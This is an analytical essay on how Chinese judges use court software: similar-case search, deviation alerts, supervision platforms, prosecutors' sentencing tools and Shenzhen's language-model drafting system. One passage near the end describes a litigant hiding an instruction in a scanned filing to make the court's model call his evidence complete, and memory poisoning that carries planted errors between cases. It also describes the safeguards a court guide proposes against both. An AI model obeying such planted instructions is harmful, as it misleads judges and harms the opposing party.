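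Or the judge may rule for Mr Sun because a local official has hinted that he should win, but cite past rulings on the burden of proof as the reason. This is **hiding the true ground**. Even if every citation is accurate, Ms Zhao can't challenge the real reason on appeal because she doesn't know what it is.

In the second and third situations, judges can use the software defensively, to protect a settled ruling from criticism. A sincere judge may still put two supporting cases in the report mainly to keep the division head from objecting.

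Sun Haibo's *指导性案例的隐性适用及其矫正* ("The implicit application of guiding cases, and how to correct it") describes a different kind of concealment, in which judges rely on a guiding case but don't mention it, which spares them from explaining why it applies. Their judgment omits the case the ruling was based on, whereas a judge who yields to an official may cite cases that had no effect on the outcome.

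### What a researcher would have to observe

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why researchers can't rely on judges' written reasons. In 2016, the team gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province about an hour to decide a fictitious appeal based on a real war crimes case. In the appeal, a general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding the atrocities even if he hadn't directed his help specifically at them.

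Each judge received one of three precedents at random. Of those who got the precedent that strongly favoured the general, 60% overturned his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. The computer recorded every ten seconds what the judges were reading. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statutes. Although 68% of the judges opened the precedent first, only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

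Past rulings clearly influenced these judges, so judges don't use them only to justify decisions they have already made. But the experiment can't measure defensive use, because the judges took part anonymously, had no superior to satisfy and didn't choose which precedent to read. To measure it, researchers could record each judge's provisional view, provide a searchable set of conflicting rulings, and tell half the judges that a division head would read their search report. If those judges cited fewer rulings against their provisional view than the others did, it would probably be because they expected the division head to read the report.

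In a real court, a researcher would need the search log, the rulings that the judge opened but didn't cite, and every saved version of the draft. The three acts should leave different traces:

| What to look for | Checking a provisional view | Finding reasons for a sincere view | Hiding the true ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the search | Usually before the draft is complete | Before or after the draft | Often after the draft, or after someone asks for support |
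| Contrary rulings | The judge reads and reports them | The judge may overlook them, or answer them | The judge opens them and leaves them out, or changes the query to avoid them |
| Effect of a strong contrary ruling | The outcome sometimes changes | The reasons change, and occasionally the outcome | The citations change but the outcome doesn't |

Discarded results are probably the most useful of these. Suppose twenty rulings are on point, twelve for lenders and eight for borrowers, and the report cites four, all for borrowers. If someone had picked four of the twenty at random, the chance of this would be:

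(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 1.4%

One such report is weak evidence of selective citation, because a judge should pick the closest cases and those might all favour borrowers. Lawyers who didn't know the outcomes could grade the twenty rulings for similarity. If a judge's reports regularly left out the closest matches when those contradicted the draft, the judge was probably citing selectively.

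Search times are a less reliable sign of when a judge reached a decision, because court logs have gaps and the judge may have decided the case in the courtroom before searching.

A researcher cannot tell from a log why a judge really ruled as they did, because a judge who sincerely favours Mr Sun and one who is obeying an official could cite the same rulings and save the same drafts. The researcher would also need evidence from outside the file, such as a record of the official's approach or an interview with someone who knew of it. Yang Zhiwen (2022), in *类案适用的司法论证* ("Judicial argument in applying similar cases"), offers a test of the reasons a judge gives. He wants judges to search first, then show that the cases are alike and answer opposing arguments. A report that meets this standard is more useful to its readers, whatever the judge's motive.

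### Does having to find support restrain judges?

Sun's criticism of hidden guiding cases suggests that defensive use would defeat the purpose of the search. He calls the practice instrumental and contrary to the rule of law, because judges take what is useful from a case and avoid having to reason from it. Much the same applies to a judge who cites two convenient rulings for Mr Sun. The SPC introduced the search so that courts would decide like cases alike, but this search would not change the outcome. In a later article, *司法类案运用的困境及突破* (2024), Sun argues that judges should treat a similar case as a whole and connect its rule to its facts and reasons, which a judge who only copies extracts does not do.

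Gu is more optimistic about past rulings in general. He thinks they restrain judges because the parties will raise them if the judge doesn't, and because each new ruling shows the public the court's position. His argument suggests that even a judge looking only for support may fail to find any. Suppose Ms Zhao's judge wanted to reject her claim even though Mr Sun had produced no evidence of an older debt. Rulings that support this should be rare, because the transfer record alone is enough for her to sue. The judge might have to drop the idea or defend it without a comparable case.

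How much this restrains judges depends on where they search. According to Gu, the public judgments website held more than 38 million judgments by January 2018. A judge who searched long enough could probably find one to support either side of most genuine disputes. Support for a weak ruling is harder to find in the SPC's small, vetted case database, but a judge who finds none there can go back to the larger collection.

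A judge who finds no supporting ruling can also press the parties to settle, because a settlement doesn't need one. Or the judge can cite a ruling that is only loosely similar and hope that no one reads it closely.

The duty to find support therefore probably stops some extreme rulings but does little to guide judges where courts already disagree. The duty would restrain judges more if the parties could read the search report. Ms Zhao's lawyer, unlike the division head, would have good reason to look for the four missing rulings.

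## When does a recommendation change the ruling?

A recommendation seems most likely to change a ruling when someone other than the judge acts on it. A division head may ask about a deviation warning, or a prosecutor may use the software's figure in the sentence they propose to the court. The judge doesn't have to trust the software in either case. Researchers have described both routes in Chinese courts, but none has counted the rulings that changed as a result.

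### A draft sentence outside the usual range

Mr Deng, another invented defendant, cheated a neighbour out of 20,000 yuan. It was his first offence, he repaid the money before the police came, and the neighbour has forgiven him. The judge drafts a seven-month sentence.

The software collects past sentences for frauds of about this size. They average 14 months, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation measures how widely the sentences spread around the average. If the spread is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. This court has set the alert at two:

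lowest sentence without an alert = 14 − (2 × 3) = 8 months

highest sentence without an alert = 14 + (2 × 3) = 20 months

Seven months is 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so the draft triggers an alert. Eight months would not.

The court's choice of threshold largely determines how often judges see alerts. If past sentences follow a bell curve, about one in 22 lies outside the range of 8 to 20 months. If the court set the alert at one standard deviation, the range would shrink to 11 to 17 months and exclude nearly a third of past sentences. At three standard deviations, the range would be 5 to 23 months, and Mr Deng's seven months would not trigger an alert.

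As in Mr Li's case, the alert may only reflect a poor comparison group, which here includes offenders who repaid nothing. A more refined method predicts a sentence from the features of the case and compares the judge's draft with that prediction. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-assisted judicial decision-making") tries this with a neural network and 460,486 published judgments. If such a model predicted nine months for Mr Deng, the judge's draft would be only two months away. However, this is a research method that no court has installed. The researchers examined two of the flagged cases with legal experts, which is too few to show how often a flagged sentence is wrong.

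Alerts can also narrow the range over time. Suppose every judge whose draft falls outside 8 to 20 months moves it to the nearest limit. When the software recalculates the range from those sentences, the standard deviation falls from 3 months to about 2.9, and the range narrows to roughly 8.2 to 19.8 months. A draft of eight months, which used to pass, now triggers an alert. The change is small, but it repeats each time the court updates the data.

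### Who sees the alert, and what the judge must do

In its December 2018 opinions on carrying out the judicial responsibility system, the SPC called for automatic warnings when the process or result of a case deviates from the norm. A month later, The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from those in similar cases.

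Fan describes the alerts as a way for court presidents and division heads to supervise judges. Courts also use other warnings. Shanghai's system compares a judge's work with a set standard at 23 points, and one in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, has 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts. The Taizhou system is meant to prevent corruption, so many of its alerts may be unrelated to sentence length.

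Fan cites an official count of 3,256 courts whose systems could automatically recommend similar cases by the end of 2021. He gives no such count for deviation warnings, so we don't know how many judges could receive one.

The SPC's national rules don't specify what a judge must do after an alert. Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University who wrote the University of Cologne essay on algorithmic control, reports that judges must justify a deviation to the court's leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Luo doesn't say which courts work this way. In such a court, Mr Deng's judge would write a note about the repayment and the neighbour's forgiveness and wait for an answer.

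The division head can't simply order eight months. The SPC's 2021 guidance on cases that need special supervision lists what leaders can do, and Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, sets out the main options:

- ask for a report on the case, or read the file;
- attend the hearing;
- ask the judge to reconsider the ruling and report back;
- send the case to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.

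The grounds for using these powers include a possible conflict with similar rulings, and the guidance also lets leaders use them where "otherwise necessary". It takes the head a minute to ask the judge to reconsider, but the judge then has to go back to the file, write an explanation and perhaps defend it at a meeting, all for a difference of one month. Redrafting the sentence at eight months clears the alert. The judge may still believe that seven was right, but has changed the ruling to avoid the work of explaining a departure.

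### "Multiple-choice justice" in Jiangsu

Luo makes the most direct claim that software changes how Chinese judges decide, in an essay from a July 2025 workshop at Cologne. He concluded from fieldwork and documents that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning and create a presumption against judges who reason independently. One provincial high court described the change to him as a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person".

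Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that their platform, which drafts whole judgments from templates, offered "multiple-choice justice" and left them little room to add their own views before the judgment became final. Their remark suggests that a judge's choices can narrow before there is a draft for a deviation warning to check, though it is not evidence about the warnings themselves.

The essay doesn't give the number of judges Luo spoke to, the number of courts or the dates. It also doesn't describe a case that one of these judges would have decided differently without the software. The remark shows that some judges in one court felt constrained, but not how common the feeling is, even in Jiangsu.

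Zuo had earlier met basic court judges in the same province who had not used their court's system at all. The two accounts needn't conflict, because a judge can ignore a list of similar cases but can't easily avoid a drafting platform if the court issues all its judgments through it. The Decoder reports that Sun Yubao, a judge in Yangzhou, Jiangsu, wrote that people expect too much of AI and that courts should strengthen the judge's role.

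Luo also writes that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. This reverses defensive use, in which judges search for cases to protect a view they already hold. The recommendation would then have changed the ruling, and the citations would hide its influence. This would be the most serious effect, but Luo gives no figures or examples for it.

### The Yibin platform

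The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan province, built a supervision platform after its judges had resisted supervision. According to *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021), many judges there objected because they wanted to try cases independently, while senior officials worried that others would see their supervision as illegitimate interference.

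In 2017 and 2018, the court wrote rules on which cases leaders should supervise and how, and then built those rules into software. The platform screens new cases against lists of criteria for criminal, civil and administrative cases, and picks out those that need supervision, such as disputes involving large groups or cases that may conflict with earlier rulings. It sends these to a court leader, who chooses a response from a fixed list. The platform also records a leader's failure to respond and any decision not to supervise. For more sensitive cases, it can also alert the court above.

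A court's supervision platform is harder for judges to ignore than a list of similar cases. If a judge misses a deadline or breaches another procedural requirement, the platform can freeze the case until a leader has reviewed it. Under the 2018 rules, a leader may send the judge similar rulings, sit in on the hearing and, where necessary, replace the judge or the whole panel.

A judge in Yibin could therefore think the software had misclassified a case and still have to answer a leader's questions about it. Whether such questions lead judges to change their rulings is unknown. Papagianneas relied on a court official's report, written to present the platform as a model, and warns that such reports can't show how judges behave or how they avoid being watched. The freeze also applies to procedural faults, so it isn't evidence that the platform stops a judge from issuing an unusual sentence.

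A similar report from Jiangxi province offers a little evidence about how judges behave. The high court there built a platform that notifies trial judges when a higher court has overturned or sent back one of their rulings, and invites them to agree or object. The report admits that trial judges were reluctant to object and that appeal judges disliked it when they did, so the invitation evidently didn't make it safe to object. It also admits that some local courts made little use of the platform.

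### Drafting for a supervisor who may be looking

An alert can affect a ruling without appearing. The judge in Mr Deng's case may know from experience that drafts below eight months trigger an alert, and so write eight from the start. A researcher who counted alerts would find none in this case and might conclude that the software had no influence.

Fan compares the judge's position to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see every cell but the prisoners can't see him. Because they never know whether he is looking, they behave as if he always is. Chinese courts have moved towards what officials call silent management, in which the software intervenes only when there is a breach of the set standards or a serious risk of one. A judge who might be watched at any moment, and whose record affects promotion, has good reason to check each draft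 against those standards first.

Fan expects a judge who thinks mainly about time and career to give up some discretion, because a standard ruling is quicker to write and safer to defend. Judges would then hand down uniform sentences without agreeing on why they are right. This pressure has probably grown since 2023, when courts began promoting new indicators of trial quality alongside the internal review of drafts, according to Fan's 2025 article. Fan draws on theory and official documents, and includes no interviews with judges who changed a draft because someone might be watching.

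In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) share some of this concern. They found that Chinese courts lead the world in using automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions, and they list weaker judicial authority among the risks. They also note that the data are incomplete and that courts often use untested algorithms, so judges may be adjusting their drafts to match a faulty standard.

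Being watched can also help a judge resist pressure. Benjamin Liebman, one of the article's co-authors, told Tim Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts* that publishing judgments online makes judges more careful and lets them turn down requests for favours by pointing out that everyone will see the result. A deviation warning might work the same way. If a local official wanted a light sentence for Mr Deng, the judge could reply that anything under eight months would set off an alert. The software would then have improved the ruling, even if the judge had no view on whether the range was right.

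Liebman doubts that algorithms can take in everything Chinese judges are supposed to consider, such as the risk of unrest or the needs of a weaker party. When such a consideration calls for a sentence outside the usual range, the judge either gets permission to depart from the range or gives the consideration less weight. He said in the interview that it was too early to tell which of these the SPC was leaning toward.

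### How much could warnings change?

Most sentences may already be close enough to the average that a warning makes no difference. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments in cases of theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic crime. The identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed near the collective norm, and only a few departed markedly.

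Such percentages are usually shares of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If these are, removing 11% would reduce a standard deviation of 3 months for frauds like Mr Deng's to 3 × √0.89, or about 2.8 months. Removing 5% would reduce it to about 2.9. So even if software made every judge sentence alike, the overall spread would hardly shrink, because most of it comes from other things, including differences between the cases.

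This fits Liebman's remark that AI will be most useful in the routine cases that need it least. But the average can hide large effects on individuals. If a defendant's judge is one of the few outliers, a warning might shorten or lengthen the sentence by a year.

Wu Yuhao would leave judges near the norm alone and concentrate on those who depart from it, especially the few who do so for several kinds of crime. An alert about a single draft is much cruder, because it treats a judge who is lenient with everyone the same as one who is lenient with Mr Deng because he repaid the money. To tell the two apart, a supervisor would have to look at many of each judge's cases together.

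### When the software advises the prosecutor

The best figures on algorithmic recommendations in Chinese criminal cases come from Shanghai's 206 system. While courts were still testing the system, Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017) described it as a tool for finding gaps and contradictions in evidence. Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant* reported its first formal use in a courtroom, where it transcribed speech and displayed information on spoken command. The system now also recommends similar cases and predicts sentences.

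Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, studied the system with data from Shanghai's procuratorate, the prosecutors' office. Their summary for the University of Cologne gives the main results:

| | With AI support | Without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' sentencing recommendations that judges accepted | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| Time to complete a case | 23% less | – |

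In the first row, the software advised the prosecutors, and the judges responded to the prosecutors' proposals. A judge could accept a proposal without knowing that the prosecutor had used the system, so this row doesn't show that judges trust the software.

Judges also face legal pressure to accept. Under China's Criminal Procedure Law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's charge and proposed sentence when a defendant pleads guilty and accepts punishment, with exceptions such as an involuntary plea or a clearly inappropriate proposal. Wu and Lin put these guilty-plea cases at 87% of all criminal cases in China. Most acceptances in both columns may therefore reflect this rule more than the judge's opinion of the proposed sentence.

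The two groups of cases may also have been different to begin with. Suppose that judges accept 80% of proposals in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used software. If 86% of the AI-supported cases were simple, the acceptance rate would be:

(0.86 × 80%) + (0.14 × 50%) = 75.8%

If only 52% of the other cases were simple, their rate would be:

(0.52 × 80%) + (0.48 × 50%) = 65.6%

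With these invented proportions, the whole gap would appear even if the software had no effect. Simple cases also finish sooner, so the same difference could account for some or all of the 23%.

Even if the software did raise the acceptance rate, the rulings may have stayed the same. The software learned from past judgments, so it should help a prosecutor guess what a judge will do. Suppose the judge would give Mr Li ten months either way. Without the software, the prosecutor proposes fourteen months and the judge rejects the proposal. With it, the prosecutor proposes ten and the judge accepts, which raises the acceptance rate without changing Mr Li's sentence.

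A higher rate of courts adopting prosecutors' sentencing proposals doesn't show that the sentences were better. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *量刑的实践及其未来走向* ("Sentencing practice and its future direction"), argues that the only proper test of a sentence is whether it matches the offender's culpability, and that the adoption rate is irrelevant. Zhou also argues that a deal between prosecutor and defendant doesn't bind the judge, who may change the proposed sentence when a defence lawyer raises a sound objection.

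Defence lawyers have little chance to object to the software's part in a proposal because, according to Wu and Lin, they have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it. Prosecutors may show its prediction to a defendant during plea negotiations. They might say that the system predicts three to five years and offer to propose the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the defendant agrees, the judge receives a proposal that both sides support and that, by law, courts should generally adopt. A wrong prediction could therefore affect the ruling without the judge seeing the software's output.

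### Anchoring and avoided accountability

Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that the software does influence prosecutors. Once they had seen its number, they found it very hard to choose a different one, even when the facts of the case might have justified a different sentence. This is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees influences their later judgment. Anchoring doesn't require trust, since people can think a number is unreliable and still adjust too little away from it.

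Suppose a prosecutor would have proposed ten months for Mr Li, but sees the software's figure of fourteen first and proposes thirteen. The judge, who might also have chosen ten, now starts from thirteen. The software's figure has then influenced the prosecutor's proposal and, through it, the judge's sentence. Wu and Lin observed the effect on prosecutors, but their finding about anchoring doesn't cover judges. An effect on judges is plausible, though a judge who accepts thirteen months may instead be following the law on guilty pleas.

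Their other concern is that the system gives officials an excuse. If a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor or judge can blame the algorithm or its developer, and the system's complexity makes that claim hard to check. The SPC's rules hold the judge responsible regardless, but a judge who expects colleagues to accept the excuse has less reason to question a doubtful number, so the excuse could still affect rulings.

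In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A substantive approach to standardising sentencing in the age of AI"), Wang Yijue (2025) fears that software meant to assist sentencing will come to lead it. Wu and Lin suggest reducing this risk by having judges form a first opinion before they consult the AI. If Mr Li's judge had to record a proposed sentence before seeing the AI's figure, and wrote ten months, a final sentence of thirteen months would at least show that the judge had changed their mind.

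An experiment could test whether a recommendation changes the ruling by showing judges the same case file with different recommended sentences. None of the studies discussed here did this with Chinese judges, though such an experiment may exist. One should be feasible, since Liu and colleagues tested the effect of precedents on judges from Zhejiang, and Fan cites an experiment by Tang Yingmao and Liu Zhuang on live-streamed trials in a court in western China. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges elsewhere, mainly in the United States, and concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

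## Do judges trust text drafted by a language model more than a recommended outcome?

Judges in Shenzhen use software to draft text in most of their civil cases, whereas many of the judges Zuo met had given up on their court's recommendations. This difference doesn't show that the Shenzhen judges trust their software more, because using a draft takes less trust than accepting a recommended sentence, which lets the software influence the outcome. A judge who asks for a draft has normally chosen the outcome already and can check the text against it. Most of the evidence concerns one city, and much of it comes from the court that built the system.

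### From filing to draft in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which supervises 11 basic courts, began experimenting with language models in 2023 and launched its system in June 2024. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), in *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* ("How Shenzhen uses AI to assist government work"), described the system for legislators who were about to visit the court. The table applies that description to Ms Zhao's loan claim.

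| Stage | What the software does | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks the claim against the conditions for filing | Whether to accept the claim |
| Reading | Organises the file and extracts the transfer, the sum and Mr Sun's older debt | Whether the extracted facts are right |
| Hearing | Prepares an outline and shows the relevant rules | What to ask and whom to believe |
| Outcome | Points out doubtful matters for the judge to resolve | Whether Ms Zhao wins, and how much |
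| Drafting | Writes the judgment from the confirmed facts and the chosen outcome | What to change, and whether to sign |

The software organises the file and helps prepare the hearing, the judge makes the main decision, and the software then writes the judgment. Senior judge Fu Luqi told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the system found discrepancies between loan agreements in one of her cases. She investigated them and resolved a long-standing dispute in a single hearing, according to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025). The software evidently influenced her questions before she reached a decision.

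This could also go wrong if, for example, the software leaves out a text message in which Mr Sun promised to pay Ms Zhao back. A judge who relies on the extracted facts may rule for him, and the draft will leave out the message too. The judge would find that the draft fits the decision, because both are based on the same incomplete facts.

### Liu and Li's study

Liu and Li combined a case study of the Shenzhen court with an experiment on real judges. They describe the court as arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically for judicial opinions. In their account, the judge decides first, the model supplies reasons, and the judge revises them.

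They then used research in the behavioural sciences to predict that this sequence may amplify judges' errors and biases, because it reinforces what the judge already believes. A judge who has to write out why Mr Sun should win may notice that his only evidence is his own statement. If the judge instead tells a model to give reasons for the same result, it can produce a plausible paragraph about the burden of proof, and the judge may become more confident.

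This could produce more wrong rulings even if the model never suggests an outcome. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the judge's first view is wrong in ten. If the judge catches four of those mistakes while writing the reasons without a model, six wrong rulings remain. Nine remain if the judge revises a model's draft instead and catches only one.

Liu and Li call the experiment's evidence mixed, so their prediction is still unproven. Liu sounded more confident in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), where he said that a convenient tool may leave people "less likely to write and think thoroughly". He added that users can easily get a model to write whatever they want. Some judges may instead read a machine's reasoning more critically than their own.

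### Will judges go on deciding first?

Liu and Li argue that this sequence, in which the judge decides before the system drafts, is typical and will last however far AI advances, because judges remain accountable for their rulings. Newer documents from Shenzhen describe the same sequence. The Hong Kong legislature's researchers wrote in May 2025 that the system drafts according to the result the judge has decided. A year later, 孟 and 刘 made this order a rule for AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps on their own but, under their guide, may only execute what the judge decides. The guide requires developers to block requests for a suggested ruling or a one-click conclusion, and the software must stop for a person's confirmation at every key decision.

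The guide does not independently support Liu and Li, because its co-drafter 刘庄 appears to be the same Liu Zhuang. It also sets out what judges should do, which may differ from what they do. 孟 and 刘 warn that a judge might tell an agent to "generate the judgment", skipping the findings of fact and the legal reasoning. They give no figures on how often this happens but evidently thought it likely enough to require a technical block.

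Accountability gives judges a good reason to control the final text, but it is a weaker reason to reject an outcome proposed by a model, because a judge can still sign and answer for that ruling. One judge told Zhang and colleagues that assistants already do the substantive work in some simple cases. If a model can handle such cases as well as an assistant, a busy judge has a reason to let it propose an outcome first.

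There is less evidence about whether other courts use the same sequence. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* reports that 23 intermediate and local courts in 11 provinces have adopted the programme, and that China has no uniform national standards for such systems, so each court has to develop its own. Some courts may choose a different order. The system Wei and colleagues designed in 2022 both predicts and drafts the judgment, and the judges Luo met in Jiangsu felt their drafting templates left them little choice.

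Liu and Li's claim therefore describes well how the Shenzhen court wants its judges to work, but it is less convincing as a forecast for every court.

### What 744 cases per judge can and can't show

The Shenzhen court reported that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. This implies an average of 495 in 2024:

249 ÷ 495 ≈ 50%

The South China Morning Post headline describes this as handling cases 50% faster, but the court counted cases per judge, not the time spent on each case.

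The size of the increase depends on which starting figure is right. In January 2025, China Daily reported that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. Compared with 600, an average of 744 is a rise of only 24%. The two sources may cover different years, or count cases or judges differently.

Changes in staffing can also raise the average. China Daily reports that from July to September 2024, just after the launch, the number of civil and commercial cases the courts resolved rose by 31%, to 87,000. The monthly average per judge rose faster, from 33 to 49, or 48.5%. If both figures compare the same courts with the same months a year earlier, fewer judges must have been sharing the work:

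1.31 ÷ 1.485 ≈ 0.88

That would be a fall of about 12% in the number of judges, which would have raised each judge's caseload even without new software.

Even if the software accounts for most of the increase, the figures don't measure how carefully judges check the drafts. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has 2,000 hours, or about four hours per case at 495 cases and 2.7 hours at 744, including reading the file, holding the hearing and attending meetings. The difference is about 80 minutes. According to China Daily, the software cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, which would save just under an hour. The rest could come from quicker reading, shorter hearings, more help from assistants, overtime or less care.

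The five minutes probably don't include revision. Two judges who receive equally good drafts in that time would count as equally productive, even if one skims the text and signs it while the other spends forty minutes checking it against the file.

China Daily also reports that the system has been used in 95% of Shenzhen's civil, commercial and administrative cases. This is much wider use than anything Zuo found, but it may include cases in which the software only checked the filing or organised the documents. By March 2025, according to the Hong Kong researchers, it had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 judgment documents. At the pace of summer 2024, the courts would have resolved about 261,000 civil and commercial cases from July to March:

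160,000 ÷ 261,000 ≈ 61%

This is only a rough guide to how often judges used the drafting tool, because some cases settle without a judgment and some of the 160,000 documents must have come from criminal or administrative cases.

The same researchers report that the appeal rate fell by 24%. Better-reasoned judgments could explain this, but so could a change in the kinds of case that reach judgment. The system also gives mediators relevant law and typical cases, which may help more cases settle, and parties who settle rarely appeal. Either way, the fall reflects how litigants reacted, so it doesn't show that judges trusted the drafts.

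### What judges say about language models

The most favourable comments come from court leaders. Kuang Xiaohua, a vice-president of the Shenzhen court, told a conference in April 2026 that the court had given "a practical answer" to the question of whether AI can be used in judging. The court's president, Zhao Juhua, has stressed that AI supports judges without taking away their responsibility. Both have reason to defend a project their court is promoting to others.

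Fu's account is more useful because she described a particular case. But she praised the software for finding a discrepancy, not for its writing. She was also speaking to state media, which would be less likely to feature a judge who had spent an evening correcting a bad draft. Neither Fu nor the two court leaders said how long judges spend on revision or how often they reject a draft.

Surveys of the wider legal profession don't fill this gap. Caixin's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) reports a survey of 404 legal professionals in mainland China by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools. It found that 88% already used AI at work. The share was 93% among lawyers and trainees and 86% among corporate counsel, compliance officers and risk managers combined. Caixin gives no separate figure for judges. Lawyers can also choose tools more freely than judges,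 whose case files contain confidential material.

孟 and 刘's rules for Shenzhen require court AI to run on a closed internal network and forbid users from installing outside tools. This suggests that judges might be tempted to use such tools, but it doesn't show whether any judge has used a public chatbot. Interviews would probably understate the practice, because a judge who had pasted part of a case file into a chatbot would have good reason not to tell a researcher.

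In their guide, 孟 and 刘 also discuss dependence more than judges have. They think judges may delegate too much either because they misunderstand what an agent can do or because delegating is convenient. Training could help a judge who overestimates the agent, but it would do little for one who knows its limits and uses it to save time.

### The SPC's own model

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, the Faxin Legal Foundation LLM. According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, it was trained on nearly 160 million published judgments, the People's Court Case Database, a library of laws and legal writing, and an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions. The court's publishing house manages the project, and Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest developed the technology. Dai and Lin report in *JUDICIOUS* that courts in Shenzhen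 and Shanghai have started using it.

Official data might make judges more willing to trust the model, since they already consult some of the same databases. But Sprick doesn't report any reactions from judges, and says that no results are available from the main Chinese test of legal models. He worries that judges may find it comforting to let AI "share responsibility" for a difficult decision, though this is his own inference.

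Sprick also cites a 2023 report on court technology, according to which 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI. This figure can't show that judges accept today's language models, because it counts courts, not judges, predates both the Shenzhen system and the SPC's model, and may include older software that fills in templates.

Tests of other models give judges some reason for caution. In the test Sprick describes, models predicted sentences well but did much worse when they had to cite the right article of law or apply it. Dai and Lin tested six models on criminal cases covering 11 charges, but analysed only the predicted charges because most of the models did so poorly on articles of law and prison terms. The three models built for legal work were no more reliable than the general ones. All six were small models of an older generation, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate current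 systems are. They do show that training on law isn't enough reason for a judge to trust a model.

### Which reasons for distrust remain?

Judges have less reason to distrust a draft than a recommendation on some grounds and more on others.

| Reason for distrust | List of similar cases | Recommended sentence | Draft for an outcome the judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | High, because many cases miss the disputed point | Depends on the comparison group | Lower, because the text is about the case in hand |
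| Opacity | The judge can read the cases but can't see what is missing | High if the screen shows only a number | Lower for the outcome, but the judge may not know what the software left out |
| Blame | The judge answers for relying on a bad match | The judge answers for the sentence and may have to explain a departure | The judge answers for the outcome and for every mistake in the text |
| Fluent text that is wrong | Low, because courts wrote the rulings | Low, because there is little text | High |

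Of the reasons judges ignore algorithmic recommendations, irrelevance weakens the most when the software drafts text. Ms Zhao's judge no longer has to look through seven rulings on interest, because the software writes about her transfer and Mr Sun's debt. A draft may still cite a ruling that doesn't fit, but the judge can delete that sentence and keep the rest.

The model's opacity also matters less, because the judge knows why Mr Sun won. The judge may still not know why the draft mentions one piece of evidence and leaves out another. The model wrote the draft after the decision, to support a result it had been given, so the draft shouldn't be read as a record of how the judge decided.

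Judges are hardly less exposed to blame when a language model drafts text than when a system recommends an outcome. They may have less to explain to a division head, because there is no recommended outcome to depart from. But they have more to answer for, because the drafted text can contain errors as small as a wrong name or date.

### Text that reads well and is wrong

A bad match in a list of cases often looks wrong as soon as the judge opens it. A wrong sentence in a fluent draft can look exactly like a right one. In Ms Zhao's case, three kinds of mistake would take different amounts of work to find:

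- The draft cites an SPC case that doesn't exist. The judge can find this out by searching for the case number.
- It says that Mr Sun's older debt dates from 2021, while the document in the file says 2023, after Ms Zhao's transfer. The judge has to open the file to notice.
- It says that Mr Sun has shown there was an older debt and concludes that the transfer repaid it. Every fact may be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because he could have owed her money and borrowed more. The judge has to think through the argument again.

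A judge who already believes that Mr Sun should win would find the third mistake the hardest to catch. If Liu and Li's argument is right, we would also expect this kind of mistake.

Mistakes can also enter through the parties' documents. Many Chinese lawyers now use AI, so judges will receive pleadings that a model helped to write. 孟 and 刘 warn that these may contain false articles of law and invented cases, which an AI agent could then rely on in its own reasoning. They want court software to flag such material and to take its law only from approved databases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, attributes American courts' greater caution partly to invented citations in court filings.

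A litigant could also mislead the software deliberately. Mr Sun might submit a scanned document containing an instruction, invisible to the judge, for the model to describe his evidence as complete. 孟 and 刘 list this as a risk and would generally not let the agent read raw case documents until other software has extracted their contents in a structured form. They also warn that an agent with long-term memory could carry a planted error from one case into later ones. A judge who checked only the writing could not notice either problem.

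More accurate models will reduce these mistakes without removing the need to check. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements that a judge could verify, and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At 744 judgments a year, that is about 246 with a mistake. If each statement is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance falls to about 4%, or 29 judgments a year. The judge would then check about 25 drafts for each one with a mistake. After a few weeks of finding nothing, a judge with three cases to finish each day could easily start skimming.
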